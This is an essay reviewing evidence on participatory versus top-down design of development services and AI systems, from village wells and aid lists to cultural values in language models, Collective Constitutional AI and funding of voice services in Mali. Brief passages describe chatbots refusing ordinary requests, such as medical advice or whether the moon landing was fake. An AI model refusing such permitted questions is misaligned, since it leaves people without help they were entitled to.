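Habib and colleagues found that the regulated process doubled the programme's effect in one region but made hardly any difference in the other, although the same staff ran it in the same way. It tended to work best in villages that started with few safe wells. The researchers think people argue with their neighbours only when they have enough to gain, because arguing is unpleasant and can damage relationships. They could not predict very accurately which villages would benefit.

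The regulated process cost the NGO about as much as the top-down one, though it took somewhat more of residents' time. Letting residents decide on their own was at most 20 percent cheaper. For wells, a good participatory process was seldom worse than the alternatives and sometimes far better, but a careless one was no better than letting the staff decide.

### Services, satisfaction and power

Participation can make people more satisfied with a decision without changing what is decided. Madajewicz and colleagues summarise an experiment by Benjamin Olken in which Indonesian villages chose local projects either by direct vote or through representatives. Direct votes made people much more satisfied, but the villages chose much the same projects. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov got similar results in a later experiment elsewhere, and also found that wider participation reduced the influence of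 elites.

Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that participation improved a design, but it can still have practical value. Before the aid experiment, more than 2,000 Indonesian village officials had refused to help with a national cash programme because residents were so angry about who was on the list. In the experiment, staff had trouble handing out the money in about 13 percent of villages that used the formula and 7 percent of those that held meetings. A ministry that needs local people to record rainfall or maintain a phone line might have good reason to care whether they are satisfied.

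Residents are also better at checking some things than others. In an earlier study, Olken found that government audits reduced corruption in village road building more than monitoring by residents did. Residents' monitoring reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials, and only when schools handed out the comment forms. People probably know whether they have been paid, but they can't easily tell how much gravel is under a road. Similarly, farmers can easily hear that a recording is unclear, but they have difficulty checking a forecast's probabilities.

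Community-driven development programmes try to change who makes decisions in a village. A donor gives villages money, lets them choose and manage their own projects, and requires them to include people whom local leaders usually ignore. The World Bank spent $85 billion on such programmes over two decades. Casey and colleagues studied one in Sierra Leone called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), which operated in a randomly chosen half of 236 villages. Each village in the programme received grants worth about $100 per household and, over three and a half years, about six months of help from a facilitator. Women and people under 35 had to have leading roles, and one of the three people who signed for the village's bank account had to be a woman.

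The villages ended up with better schools and latrines, more trade and more household possessions. But after the project ended, women were no more likely than before to attend meetings or speak at them, and the chiefs had as much control as in other villages. The other villages received nothing, so the experiment shows the combined effect of money and participation, but not whether a ministry with the same budget would have done worse. Participation was also expensive, because the programme spent about a dollar on training, facilitation and oversight for every dollar in grants.

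Critics argued that four years was too short for village institutions to change. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up 11 years after the launch, by which time a second phase had brought the total cost to about $5 million. The gains in services and trade had mostly lasted, at 0.20 standard deviations (a unit based on how much villages normally differ from one another). Institutions now showed a small but measurable improvement too, of 0.06 standard deviations. Before the results came out, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict them, and policymakers in Sierra Leone expected considerably more.

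Other trials have mostly had similar results. Katherine Casey's 2018 synthesis found that such programmes deliver infrastructure but do little to change institutions, at least in the short run. A large 2013 review of participatory development by the World Bank economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao distinguishes participation that a community starts itself from participation that an outside organisation sets up. Madajewicz and colleagues cite this review for the older evidence in favour of participation, but note that most of this evidence is purely descriptive or comes from places where the community or the organisation had chosen a participatory approach. Such places may well have done better even without participation.

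Another experiment in Sierra Leone compared broadening participation with delegating to skilled residents. Villages could compete for $2,500 infrastructure grants, which judges awarded to the best proposals. Normally the chief would take charge. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) found that villages did better when the researchers publicly encouraged them to give the task to their most skilled residents, while attempts to broaden participation made little difference. However, a contest like this rewards people who can write good proposals, and it would miss a badly written request for something the village needed more. The skilled people were also villagers themselves, not outside consultants. For a design workshop, this suggests giving the schoolteacher or the radio editor responsibility for the details once the village has decided what it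 wants.

### AI systems already in use

Trials of AI tools mostly test whether having the tool is better than not having it, rather than comparing ways of designing it. One of the largest took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, which tested an assistant based on OpenAI's models. The assistant checks a clinician's decisions during the visit and warns of likely mistakes, but the clinician makes the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

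The paper attributes this success partly to fitting the assistant into the way clinicians already worked, and partly to actively encouraging them to use it. This is not clear evidence for participation. Penda knew its own clinics better than a laboratory in San Francisco did, but it was still a company making decisions for its employees. No group of clinicians used a version designed without Penda's local knowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the 16 percent was due to that knowledge and how much to the model.

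The evidence on farming advice also lacks a comparison between participatory and top-down design. The trial with Indian rice farmers compared people who were offered phone-based advice with people who were not, and the Kenyan trial of generative AI is still under way. Surveys and usage records for FarmerChat show how many farmers return to it, but there is no version built without farmers' participation to compare it with.

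*GeoFarmer* (Eitzinger, Cock and colleagues, 2019) describes in more detail how users change a system. The tool, which does not use AI, lets farmers and agricultural experts exchange observations by smartphone, website or automated phone call. Its developers revised it during five pilots in Tanzania, Uganda, Colombia and Ghana. In Tanzania, participants in the training sessions asked for translated buttons and a way to work offline. The developers added an offline mode when they reached a part of Uganda with hardly any mobile data. In one part of Colombia, even the phone calls failed because of poor coverage, so local facilitators had to question most farmers in person.

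These changes clearly made the tool more useful, but they concerned how it worked, and the developers had already decided what it was for. The early suggestions came from training sessions for three young agricultural officers who would collect the data, so farmers had less influence than the word "participatory" might imply. An engineer who spent a day testing the tool in Uganda with a poor signal would probably have thought of an offline mode too. Projects like this one usually combine testing a system where people will use it with giving those people a say, although the two are separate.

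The same ambiguity affects the best-known failure, Google's screening system in the Thai eye clinics. Okolo argues that nurses and patients could have prevented its problems if the researchers had involved them before it was in use. That is a reasonable guess, because any nurse there could have told the researchers about the poor lighting for photographs or the slow internet. But Okolo also mentions that the researchers did fieldwork before and after they introduced the system. Visiting the clinics was evidently not enough, or it came too late to change a model already trained on better images. We can't tell from one failed project whether joining the design team would have given the nurses more influence than the fieldwork did.

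### What top-down design does better

The case for top-down design rests on more than expertise, because a central team can also see differences between villages that no single village can. In Indonesia, each village had a fixed number of payments to hand out. This suited the meetings, because residents can rank their neighbours but don't know whether their poorest family is poorer than the poorest family 50 kilometres away. Alatas and colleagues calculate that if the formula had compared households across villages, it would have made about 6 percentage points fewer errors than the meetings, twice the gap they found. A weather model that learns from thousands of rain gauges has the same kind of advantage over what one village remembers about its weather.

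A formula also applies the same rule to everyone, and anyone who has it can check the result. In Niger, this seems to have mattered to people who suspected their neighbours of favouritism. People may trust an AI model less than a simple formula, because a model with millions of parameters is much harder to explain than a list of 49 household characteristics.

Participation also costs money. An Indonesian village meeting of less than two hours cost $65 at 2009 prices, not counting residents' time. It served an average of 54 households, so the cost was about $1.20 each. That is already twice the 60 cents per farmer that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend on AI forecasts, so a meeting in every village could easily cost more than the service itself.

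But a team can learn from users without holding a meeting in every village. Fifty workshops at $10,000 each, a generous estimate, would cost $500,000, or half a cent for each of the 100 million farmers the foundation hopes to reach. Cost is a poor reason to consult nobody at that scale. If the service covered only 20 villages, the same workshops would cost more than the rest of the project, and a few days of fieldwork with a cheap prototype would make more sense.

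### From wells to software

The Bangladeshi result should be applied to AI with caution, mainly because an AI system can serve many people who had no part in designing it. A village can decide where to put its own well, but fifty villages that advise on a national forecasting service share it with thousands that nobody consulted. The regulated meetings worked because the people who would share a well bargained with one another over who could use it, and a workshop in one district cannot settle that for people in another.

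Local knowledge is more likely than satisfaction to carry over to other villages. If farmers in 50 villages say they can't read text messages, the same is probably true in many others, and a designer can account for it everywhere. Indonesian villagers were content with a meeting that most of them hadn't attended, but it was their own village's meeting. A farmer may not feel the same about a service that strangers in another region approved.

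Software is also easier to change than a badly placed well, because a developer can reword a message overnight. It therefore matters less that users get everything right at the start and more that they can still demand changes a year later. The village experiments provide little evidence on this, because most of the decisions they studied were made once.

In some ways, the trials also tested both approaches under better conditions than they would ordinarily have. The top-down provider in Bangladesh was conscientious and collected information from residents before choosing a site, and Niger's committees followed detailed scripts in local languages. A ministry that never visits, or a workshop organised hurriedly before a funding deadline, could do much worse than either.

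Researchers could partly avoid the problem with software by studying decisions that can differ from place to place within a single system. A forecasting service can cover different crops in different villages, send its messages by phone or radio, and warn of a dry spell when the risk reaches 20 percent or only when it reaches 40. Researchers could randomly assign villages either to have the ministry make these choices or to make them themselves at a meeting with rules like those in Bangladesh. With 200 villages, researchers would have 200 sets of decisions to compare instead of two apps. They could count how many men and women change their planting after a forecast, and how often a warning turns out to be false.

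Such a trial would not test whether the villages want forecasts. To test that, researchers would also need to give some villages the money and let them spend it on something else.

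## Can communities shape large models built elsewhere?

Penda Health decided how its assistant would fit into visits at its Nairobi clinics, but OpenAI had trained the model that checked for mistakes. Small teams can now build village services in the same way. Instead of training software for one task, they use a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that supports many applications. Many foundation models are large language models, which learn to produce text from billions of words of existing text. Using one saves a team a lot of work, and the service can answer questions that nobody anticipated in the workshops. But a company elsewhere has already made many decisions before the first workshop begins.

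The company chose the text that the model learned from, much of it from the internet, and what to reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, found that these people are typically crowdworkers or contractors, and that the developers decide what counts as a better answer. The company also decides what the model should refuse. A chatbot that won't give medical advice may protect someone who lives near a clinic, but it leaves someone who lives a day's walk from one without any advice.

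### The values that models express by default

People want a wider range of answers from chatbots than they get. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 language models. In their example, one user struggling with a loss might want comfort from their faith, while another might want a reminder that healing takes time.

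The participants chose among four answers to everyday questions. In every country, their choices ranged from traditional to secular, and from concern with security to self-expression. The models' English answers nearly all fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar result for more recent models. It sorts respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, into five types according to their values. Current language models were closest to the smallest type, which made up 10.5 percent of respondents.

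A model can still contain good information about other people's values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put the same survey's questions about 40 countries to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When a country was named, the models generally placed it close to its latest survey result, although their answers lagged several years behind. When a country's values had changed direction, the models rarely reproduced the change. Missing information is therefore probably a smaller problem than how the models behave when no country is named. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the older models they tested.

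National averages don't show whether a model gets local customs right. *First African Digital Humanism Summer School 2025* (Mukamakuza, Lanzenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on greetings in five cultures: Baganda (Uganda), Luo (Kenya), Hausa (Nigeria), Chinese and Brazilian. Seven summer school participants from these five countries ran the test in Kigali, Rwanda, in July 2025. They wrote two prompts for each culture, one in which a young woman greeted her elders properly and one in which she broke with custom, for example by offering a casual handshake. People who knew each culture then judged the models' text and pictures.

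The models often showed Baganda women standing, although custom expects them to kneel. Grok showed a young Hausa woman shaking hands with elders, which the judges considered disrespectful. GPT-4o got some Luo gestures right, but Gemini and Grok made mistakes in Dholuo, the Luo language. The models showed Chinese people kneeling, although this is largely obsolete in Chinese cities. They also showed some of the Brazilian women as men.

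These are real mistakes, but the study is too small and subjective to rank the models or estimate how often they fail. OpenAI and Google have also released several newer models since. The judges also had to decide what the custom was. Counting a standing Baganda woman as an error favors the view of people who want to keep the custom, and some Baganda women might disagree. The Chinese example shows how quickly such a test can go out of date.

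### What people in African countries ask for

In November 2023, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues surveyed 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa about AI in health care for *Nteasee* (2025). They also interviewed 50 experts in health, policy and AI, most of whom lived in Africa. About three-quarters of the survey respondents said they would likely trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98 percent thought AI would benefit people in their country. Yet 66 percent also believed it would strengthen rich countries at Africa's expense.

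The experts talked much more about mistrust, which they attributed to colonial history and a lack of transparency and accountability. They wanted developers to involve communities starting with the choice of problem, support local languages, and store data in Africa.

Asiedu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not assume the public shares the experts' worries. An experiment within the survey supports this. Some respondents read about a data collection project run by an international organisation called HealthMax, and the others read about the same project run by a local one called HealthMax Afrique. Of those who read about the international organisation, 56 percent had serious privacy concerns, compared with 46 percent of those who read about the local one, but the two groups were about equally worried about exploitation and colonialism.

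However, everyone in the survey had finished high school, could read complex English very well and had heard of AI. We can learn little from their answers about farmers who need a voice service because they can't read. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which has a commercial interest in whether people trust AI.

Workshops in Ocean View, a low-income suburb of Cape Town, produced more specific requests. The apartheid government created Ocean View in 1968 for people it forced out of nearby areas. Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues held three full-day workshops there with a local youth organisation between October 2024 and February 2025 (*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, 2026). The participants included teachers, home farmers, dancers and musicians.

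At home, most participants spoke Afrikaaps, which some people regard as a dialect of Afrikaans and others as a separate language. Participants said AI systems left it out completely. One group designed Dinges, a translator that would speak Afrikaaps and understand its cultural context. Another designed AlvinBot, which would work offline and help people write CVs and study. Cost came up repeatedly. "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread?" one man asked (R50 is about $3). Some older participants worried that young people would no longer come to them for advice, and one insisted that older people must also have a say in the technology.

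The final workshop asked people to think of local problems and then imagine AI systems to solve them, so the designs were bound to be AI systems. In an earlier session, one participant had pointed out that Ocean View had only one high school and that many pupils dropped out to earn money for their families. His group designed a learning app, but a second school or a grant for pupils might have helped more. Oluwatuyi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend more open questions. Attendance also fell from 24 to 18 and then 12, mainly because people had relatives to care for or worked irregular hours. The final designs may therefore reflect the wishes of people with more free time.

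### What a local team can change

Several of Ocean View's wishes do not require a new foundation model. The easiest thing for a team to change is the prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much this helps. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using different prompts for 13 combinations of country and language, and measured the gap between the models' answers and people's. The table shows how much of the gap each prompt closed on average, compared with a plain question in English. A negative figure means the gap grew.

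| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in the local language, without naming a country | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| States which country the user is from | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Tells the model to answer as a person from that country | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Asks the model to predict how a person from that country would answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

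Translating the question or mentioning the user's country made little difference for most models. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four, but even then about four-fifths of the gap remained. Kenya was among the countries where predictions improved most, although the comparison there covered only people who took the survey in English.

Predicting public opinion well is also different from giving good advice. If most people in a country think a wife should obey her husband, a model that predicts this correctly should not necessarily tell a woman to obey. A local team will probably do better by writing down how the service should behave, such as "mention the free clinic first", than by naming a country and hoping the model draws the right conclusions.

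A team can also connect the model to its own documents. When someone asks a question, software searches the documents and passes the relevant parts to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This would suit many of the questions that people in Ocean View put to an Afrikaaps chatbot designed by a local artist, such as the date of the next pension payout or the way from the police station to the clinic. A general model may lack these facts or have outdated ones, but a local organisation can keep a list of them and correct it the same day. For a small community this is probably the most useful change, because residents can decide which sources the service relies on. The model may still misread a document or refuse to discuss what it contains.

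Dialect is harder. A team can fine-tune a model on examples of Afrikaaps if the company allows it or has released the model openly, but someone has to collect the examples. Another study from the Kigali summer school shows the difficulty for Yoruba, Kinyarwanda and Amharic. Reddit posts in these languages were scarce and full of English, while local news sites had plenty of clean text. Software that identifies languages was almost perfect on the news but did poorly on the posts. The study recommends news as training text, which makes sense for a model that must learn grammar, but news alone probably leaves out much of what a chatbot needs to understand how people talk. Oluwatuyi and colleagues also warn that a model could learn the words of a dialect but miss their cultural meaning.

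Testing a model gives a community grounds for choosing another one, though it does not improve the model itself. Residents could write 50 questions they would really ask, agree on what a good answer must contain, and try several models before the team builds anything. The Kigali participants did something similar with greetings. The team should repeat the test whenever the company updates the model, and include questions from people who disagree about local customs.

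Finally, the community can decide not to use the model. Suresh and colleagues want patients and staff at a clinic, for instance, to decide together whether they want a tool based on a language model at all. This choice means more when there is an alternative, as there is for many village services. Tabale used recorded messages and key presses to invite farmers to meetings, and a language model would have added cost without making the invitations clearer.

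None of these options changes what the company has built into the model. A prompt cannot supply Afrikaaps that the model never learned, and a fine-tuned model inherits the original's biases, as Suresh and colleagues point out. A local team also has no say over which languages the company adds next.

### How public views become rules for a model

Some developers have asked the public how a model should behave. The best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It used Anthropic's method of training a model on a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, the model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model learns to produce more answers like it. The public can therefore influence the model by writing the principles.

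Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region:

1. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
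3. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It gave each statement a score by multiplying the share of people who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
4. The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
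6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The scoring rule favours statements that both groups support. Suppose 99 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69, just below the cut-off of about 0.72. If the first group is twice as large as the second, 89 percent of all participants support the statement, but it still fails.

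*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule partly answers this objection, but it protects only groups that the software detects. The software would merge a small minority with unusual needs into one of the two large groups.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. But the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing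 was fake, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences suggest that public input changed the model, since the two models differed only in their constitutions. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained with constitutions. Participants therefore could not check whether the principles they wrote had worked. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although these conflicts are often what a community most needs to settle.

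The same process would need major changes in a village. Huang and colleagues excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. In many low-resource settings, that filter would exclude most of the people whose views were already missing. For such communities, the researchers recommend more explanation, more time for discussion and adaptation to local languages and customs.

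Google DeepMind tried a slower method with fewer people. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed specific chatbot conversations instead of general principles. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that anyone with five years in industry was no longer underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't judge this and referred the user to somebody who could.

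Two researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with the ones developers wrote for three models: Claude, Llama 2 and DeepMind's own Sparrow. About 21 percent of the participants' rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4 percent of Sparrow's and none of the others'. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 percent of the participants' rules and between 31 and 73 percent of the developers'. The participants also wanted sources for factual claims and fewer assumptions about the user.

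The differences may partly reflect the choice of conversations, which the researchers selected to provoke discussion of harmful speech about each group. None of the rules covered privacy or other human rights, but participants may still have cared about these rights. The project produced a set of rules and did not retrain a model, so it shows that people outside a company notice different things but doesn't test whether their rules would make a chatbot better.

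Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, collected preferences on a larger scale. They noted that people can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. When developers ask a model for four answers to the same question, the answers tend to be similar, and in 60 to 80 percent of cases none of the four reflected traditional values or a concern with security. The researchers found that asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent on average.

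Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this technique, contains 233,319 comparisons between answers, made by 3,603 people from the same five countries, none of them in Africa. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and participants often explained their choices.

The researchers also tested whether more varied answers affect training. They fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models to favour particular values. Models trained on the usual, similar answers beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, but those trained on varied answers won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. Another AI model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that developers could teach a model a wider range of values, but not that the participants' own choices have changed one.

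A local team may find asking a model for varied answers more useful than the dataset. The organisers of a workshop in Ocean View could have a model write four different replies to a real question, then let residents choose one or reject them all. The residents' choices could guide how the team writes the prompt, even if there were too few to train a model.

### The limits of asking everyone about everything

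Suresh and colleagues doubt that such efforts can give communities much power over a foundation model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaningful participation depends on context, because people know most about their own work, needs and risks.
2. A foundation model is supposed to work for nearly everyone and every purpose, so its developers have to ask about general principles.
3. The companies that control these models have little reason to share decisions about their data, purpose or use.
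4. So participation in the foundation model itself can rarely go beyond giving opinions.

They call this limit the "participatory ceiling". A teacher may have no strong view on whether a chatbot should prioritise being respectful or conveying clear intentions, but she can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom. They also criticise Collective Constitutional AI for dropping controversial statements, such as those on whether individual or collective good should come first. Participants could influence the model's tone, but not what it was for or whether Anthropic should release it.

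The argument is convincing about power but somewhat too pessimistic about results. The American participants' general remarks about disability seem to have reduced a measurable bias, and even a small improvement to a company's model can reach millions of people. STELA also shows that developers can ask people about specific conversations without limiting the model to one use. And some problems can't wait for local solutions. If a model handles Afrikaaps badly, every organisation in Ocean View will face the same problem until somebody improves or replaces the model.

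Suresh and colleagues propose adding participation at two levels above the foundation. At the middle level, the "subfloor", organisations in one field, such as health care, share data, tests and rules. At the top level, the "surface", a community decides on a particular service. In one example, patient groups identify the risks that matter most to their members and collect recordings of different accents to improve a shared model that transcribes medical appointments. Each hospital then decides with its patients whether to use the model.

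For farmers in northern Ghana, the middle level could be a group of farmers' organisations and universities that maintains checked advice on local crops, recordings in Dagbani and a common set of test questions. Fifty villages could share the cost of a test that none could afford alone. Each village could then concentrate on whether it wants the service and who may use it, rather than having to discover for itself that a model confuses two pests.

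The middle level could also give communities some bargaining power. Suresh and colleagues imagine journalists negotiating with AI companies through their union, because no single writer has enough influence. Organisations that hold rare recordings of a language might likewise offer them only in return for better support. Whether they can do this depends on who owns the data.

The proposal has mostly not been put into practice. Suresh and colleagues discussed their three case studies with experts, but the cases are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether such groups would remain open to ordinary members. A farmers' organisation that decides which advice counts as correct has a lot of power over farmers who disagree. It could also leave out herders as easily as a company could, although herders would know where to complain.

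### When a smaller model is better

A community could also avoid much of the problem by using a small model of its own. Such a model can run offline on a cheap device, which AlvinBot's designers wanted, and Oluwatuyi and colleagues mention compressed models as a promising way to do this. Local data can matter more than size. In Bambara speech recognition, a RobotsMali model made fewer errors than a Meta model about 60 times as large.

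But speech recognition is a narrow task. A small language model trained on farming advice will be of little use for questions about school applications or pensions, and a team would have to find new data for each subject. Small models also tend to start from somebody else's large one, as the Ghanaian and Malian speech recognisers did, so people far from the community still make some of the decisions.

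*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a method in which several small models, each representing a community or point of view, work together with a general one. Developers can add another community's model without retraining the general one, so that community doesn't have to wait for a company to decide that its language or values matter. Somebody still has to choose what goes into the model that represents "the Hausa" or "Ocean View", and a single model for each community could hide disagreements within that community. The general model also needs an internet connection or a powerful computer, which many villages lack.

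The best choice depends on what people want to do. The date of the next pension payout has one correct answer, so a recorded message is cheaper than any language model and less likely to be wrong. Reporting rainfall by voice needs only a few dozen words, which a small local model can learn. Help with a job application requires broad knowledge and fluent writing, so a large model may be worth its cost even if its makers never consulted anyone in Ocean View. The applicant can read the letter, or have someone read it aloud, and change whatever sounds wrong before sending it.

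## Who owns, controls and pays for the system afterwards?

Whichever model a village chooses, somebody has to pay for the phone line, repair the equipment and decide who may use the recordings. These decisions can undo what people agreed in a workshop. Tabale, the service that called Malian farmers to meetings, still had willing users in 2014, when a telecom company dropped the platform it ran on.

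### Who pays whom

To estimate whether a service can survive without grants, Bon and colleagues use a method called e3value, which two of them had developed for online businesses. It assumes that people give up something of value only in return for something else of value. If the estimates show that a business would lose money, the researchers change the prices or redesign the service.

Their worked example is Foroba Blon, which lets village reporters in Mali phone in spoken news for local radio stations. In one possible business model, large broadcasters such as Al Jazeera or the BBC would buy news from places where they have no reporters:

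1. The broadcaster pays Foroba Blon for each news item.
2. Foroba Blon pays the radio station for the item, and a web host for putting it online.
3. The station pays the village reporter for the item, and the phone company for the call that uploads it.
4. The reporter pays the phone company for the call to the station.

The published example contains no prices, so the figures in this table are invented.

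| | Income per item | Costs | Left over from 40 items a month | Left over from 20 items a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foroba Blon | €10 | €6 per item, plus €100 a month for hosting | €60 | −€20 |
| Radio station | €6 | €3 for the reporter and €1 for the call | €80 | €40 |
| Village reporters | €3 | €0.50 for the call | €100 | €50 |

With 20 items a month, the station and the reporters still earn money. But Foroba Blon loses €20, so the service will eventually stop for everyone. It needs at least 25 items a month to break even (100 / 4). Varying the numbers like this shows that the most important estimate is the number of items the broadcaster buys, which nobody in the village controls.

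Foroba Blon came out of VOICES, a project that the European Union funded from 2010 to 2013. The project's brochure, *Voice-based mobile services for social development*, reports calculations suggesting that the service could pay for itself. It also reports that Al Jazeera used Foroba Blon to monitor elections in Ghana in 2012 and Kenya in 2013. That is encouraging, but elections are infrequent, and neither of these was in Mali. The village reporters more often cover weddings, funerals and lost animals, which a foreign broadcaster is unlikely to buy. If Foroba Blon depended on foreign broadcasters for income, it would be under pressure to collect different news.

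Baart and colleagues mention another source of income, the money Radio Sikidolo earns from announcements and advertisements. This may bring in less, but people who pay to announce a local wedding want much the same service as listeners do.

### What became of RadioMarché

RadioMarché, from the same project, helped farmers around Tominian in Mali sell honey, shea butter and other forest products. It built on a system the NGO Sahel Eco had set up in 2010 (de Boer, De Leenheer and colleagues, 2012, *RadioMarché*). In that earlier system, farmers' representatives texted their offers to a Sahel Eco employee, who compiled a weekly bulletin and emailed it to three radio stations from a cyber café. A fourth station had no internet and needed a printed copy. With RadioMarché, the employee typed the offers into a web form and software assembled a spoken bulletin from recorded phrases. Stations could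 then phone a local number and play the bulletin on air.

Some farmers found it very useful. The brochure quotes Zakary Diarra, a beekeeper who sold all 200 litres of his honey after a broadcast and could then pay for his four children's schooling. But the project chose which farmers to quote, so we cannot tell how common such results were.

The farmers and buyers who benefited from RadioMarché do not seem to have paid for it. The radio stations charged for their broadcasts, and a Sahel Eco employee did the data entry. Sahel Eco presumably covered the fees and the wage every month with donors' money. Early in the project, de Boer and colleagues expected that RadioMarché could support itself even with few users.

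That forecast was probably too optimistic. *ICT4D as Digital Humanism & Global Development* (Bon, 2025) describes how the programme moved from VOICES and a platform run by the telecom company Orange to the Kasadaka, "in search for more sustainable solutions". This suggests the earlier arrangement was hard to keep going, although Bon does not say whether money was the main reason or what happened to RadioMarché.

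The developers had foreseen part of the problem and built two versions of RadioMarché. One ran on Orange's platform, which came with technical support and could handle growth. The other ran on a laptop in Tominian with a device that connected it to the phone network, so it depended less on a telecom company. But the laptop version still needed somebody to enter the offers and pay the stations.

Orange's platform was open-source software, which anyone is allowed to copy and run, but people may not have the means to do so. Tabale seems to have used the same platform, and it still ended. To keep it running, its users would have needed a server, a connection to the phone network and a technician.

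The programme's ideas seem to have lasted better than its original services. Developers rebuilt Foroba Blon on the Kasadaka, and Radio Sikidolo's director learned to change it himself. In *Ney Yibeogo*, Baart, Bon and colleagues justify teaching him by noting that a Malian radio station cannot afford foreign programmers, so a service lasts only if local people can maintain it. They hope that small local firms will make a living by building such services for others. Bon's history does not list the services that still run. It names only three members of the original research team who are still active, and just one of them works at a Ghanaian university.

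### Other people who might pay

A local institution may take over the costs. Alliance Bioversity-CIAT's *Making market information work for neglected crops in Niger* reports that regional chambers of agriculture signed agreements with community radio stations to continue farming programmes after a pilot project. A business may also pay. The Communication Initiative describes a station in Gulu, Uganda, whose market programme became popular enough to attract a private sponsor, but calls the case unique.

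A large company can run the service itself, as Orange did in Mali with Sénèkéla, which offered market prices through a phone menu and advice from farming experts on a helpline. The helpline cost 50 CFA francs (about 10 US cents) a minute, according to the mobile operators' association GSMA (2015). In 2009, people in Ranawa, Burkina Faso, typically spent 1,000 to 5,000 francs a month on their phones, so a five-minute call costing 250 francs would have taken 5 to 25 percent of that.

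Sénèkéla's price menu had 50,000 to 60,000 subscribers a month, according to a contributor to an online forum run by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. The contributor warned that Orange was charging less than the service cost to run, which threatened the service's survival, and that even at that price poor farmers might be unable to afford it.

### Donors' goals and donors' deadlines

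A donor's general goal may be better than users' specific requests, for example if it includes women whom local leaders would leave out. The goal becomes a problem when it determines what gets built and nobody checks whether the result suits the users.

Bon's example is One Laptop per Child, which set out in 2005 to give schoolchildren in poorer countries a cheap computer. The "$100 laptop" cost $160, excluding delivery, maintenance and teacher training. The minimum order was at first a million laptops and later 250,000, so the customers had to be governments rather than schools, whose teachers might have preferred fewer laptops and more training. Peru's government spent $225 million.

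Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from non-profits, government agencies and international organisations about 14 projects that applied AI to social problems. Only two of the projects had led to a system in real use, though some of the others were unfinished. Many interviewees, but not all, had expected a finished product.

In one project, an organisation sent a technology company several ideas for using AI. The company chose which to support, and the organisation's priority was not among them. The grant provided a student research team for three months. The team published a paper about a model for analysing policy documents, but the funding ended before the organisation could use the model. Another project had a year to develop software to track bees in Indian cities, which was too short for such a difficult task. An interviewee who worked on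 a platform for humanitarian data described building it "with all the things the funder wants to see in it".

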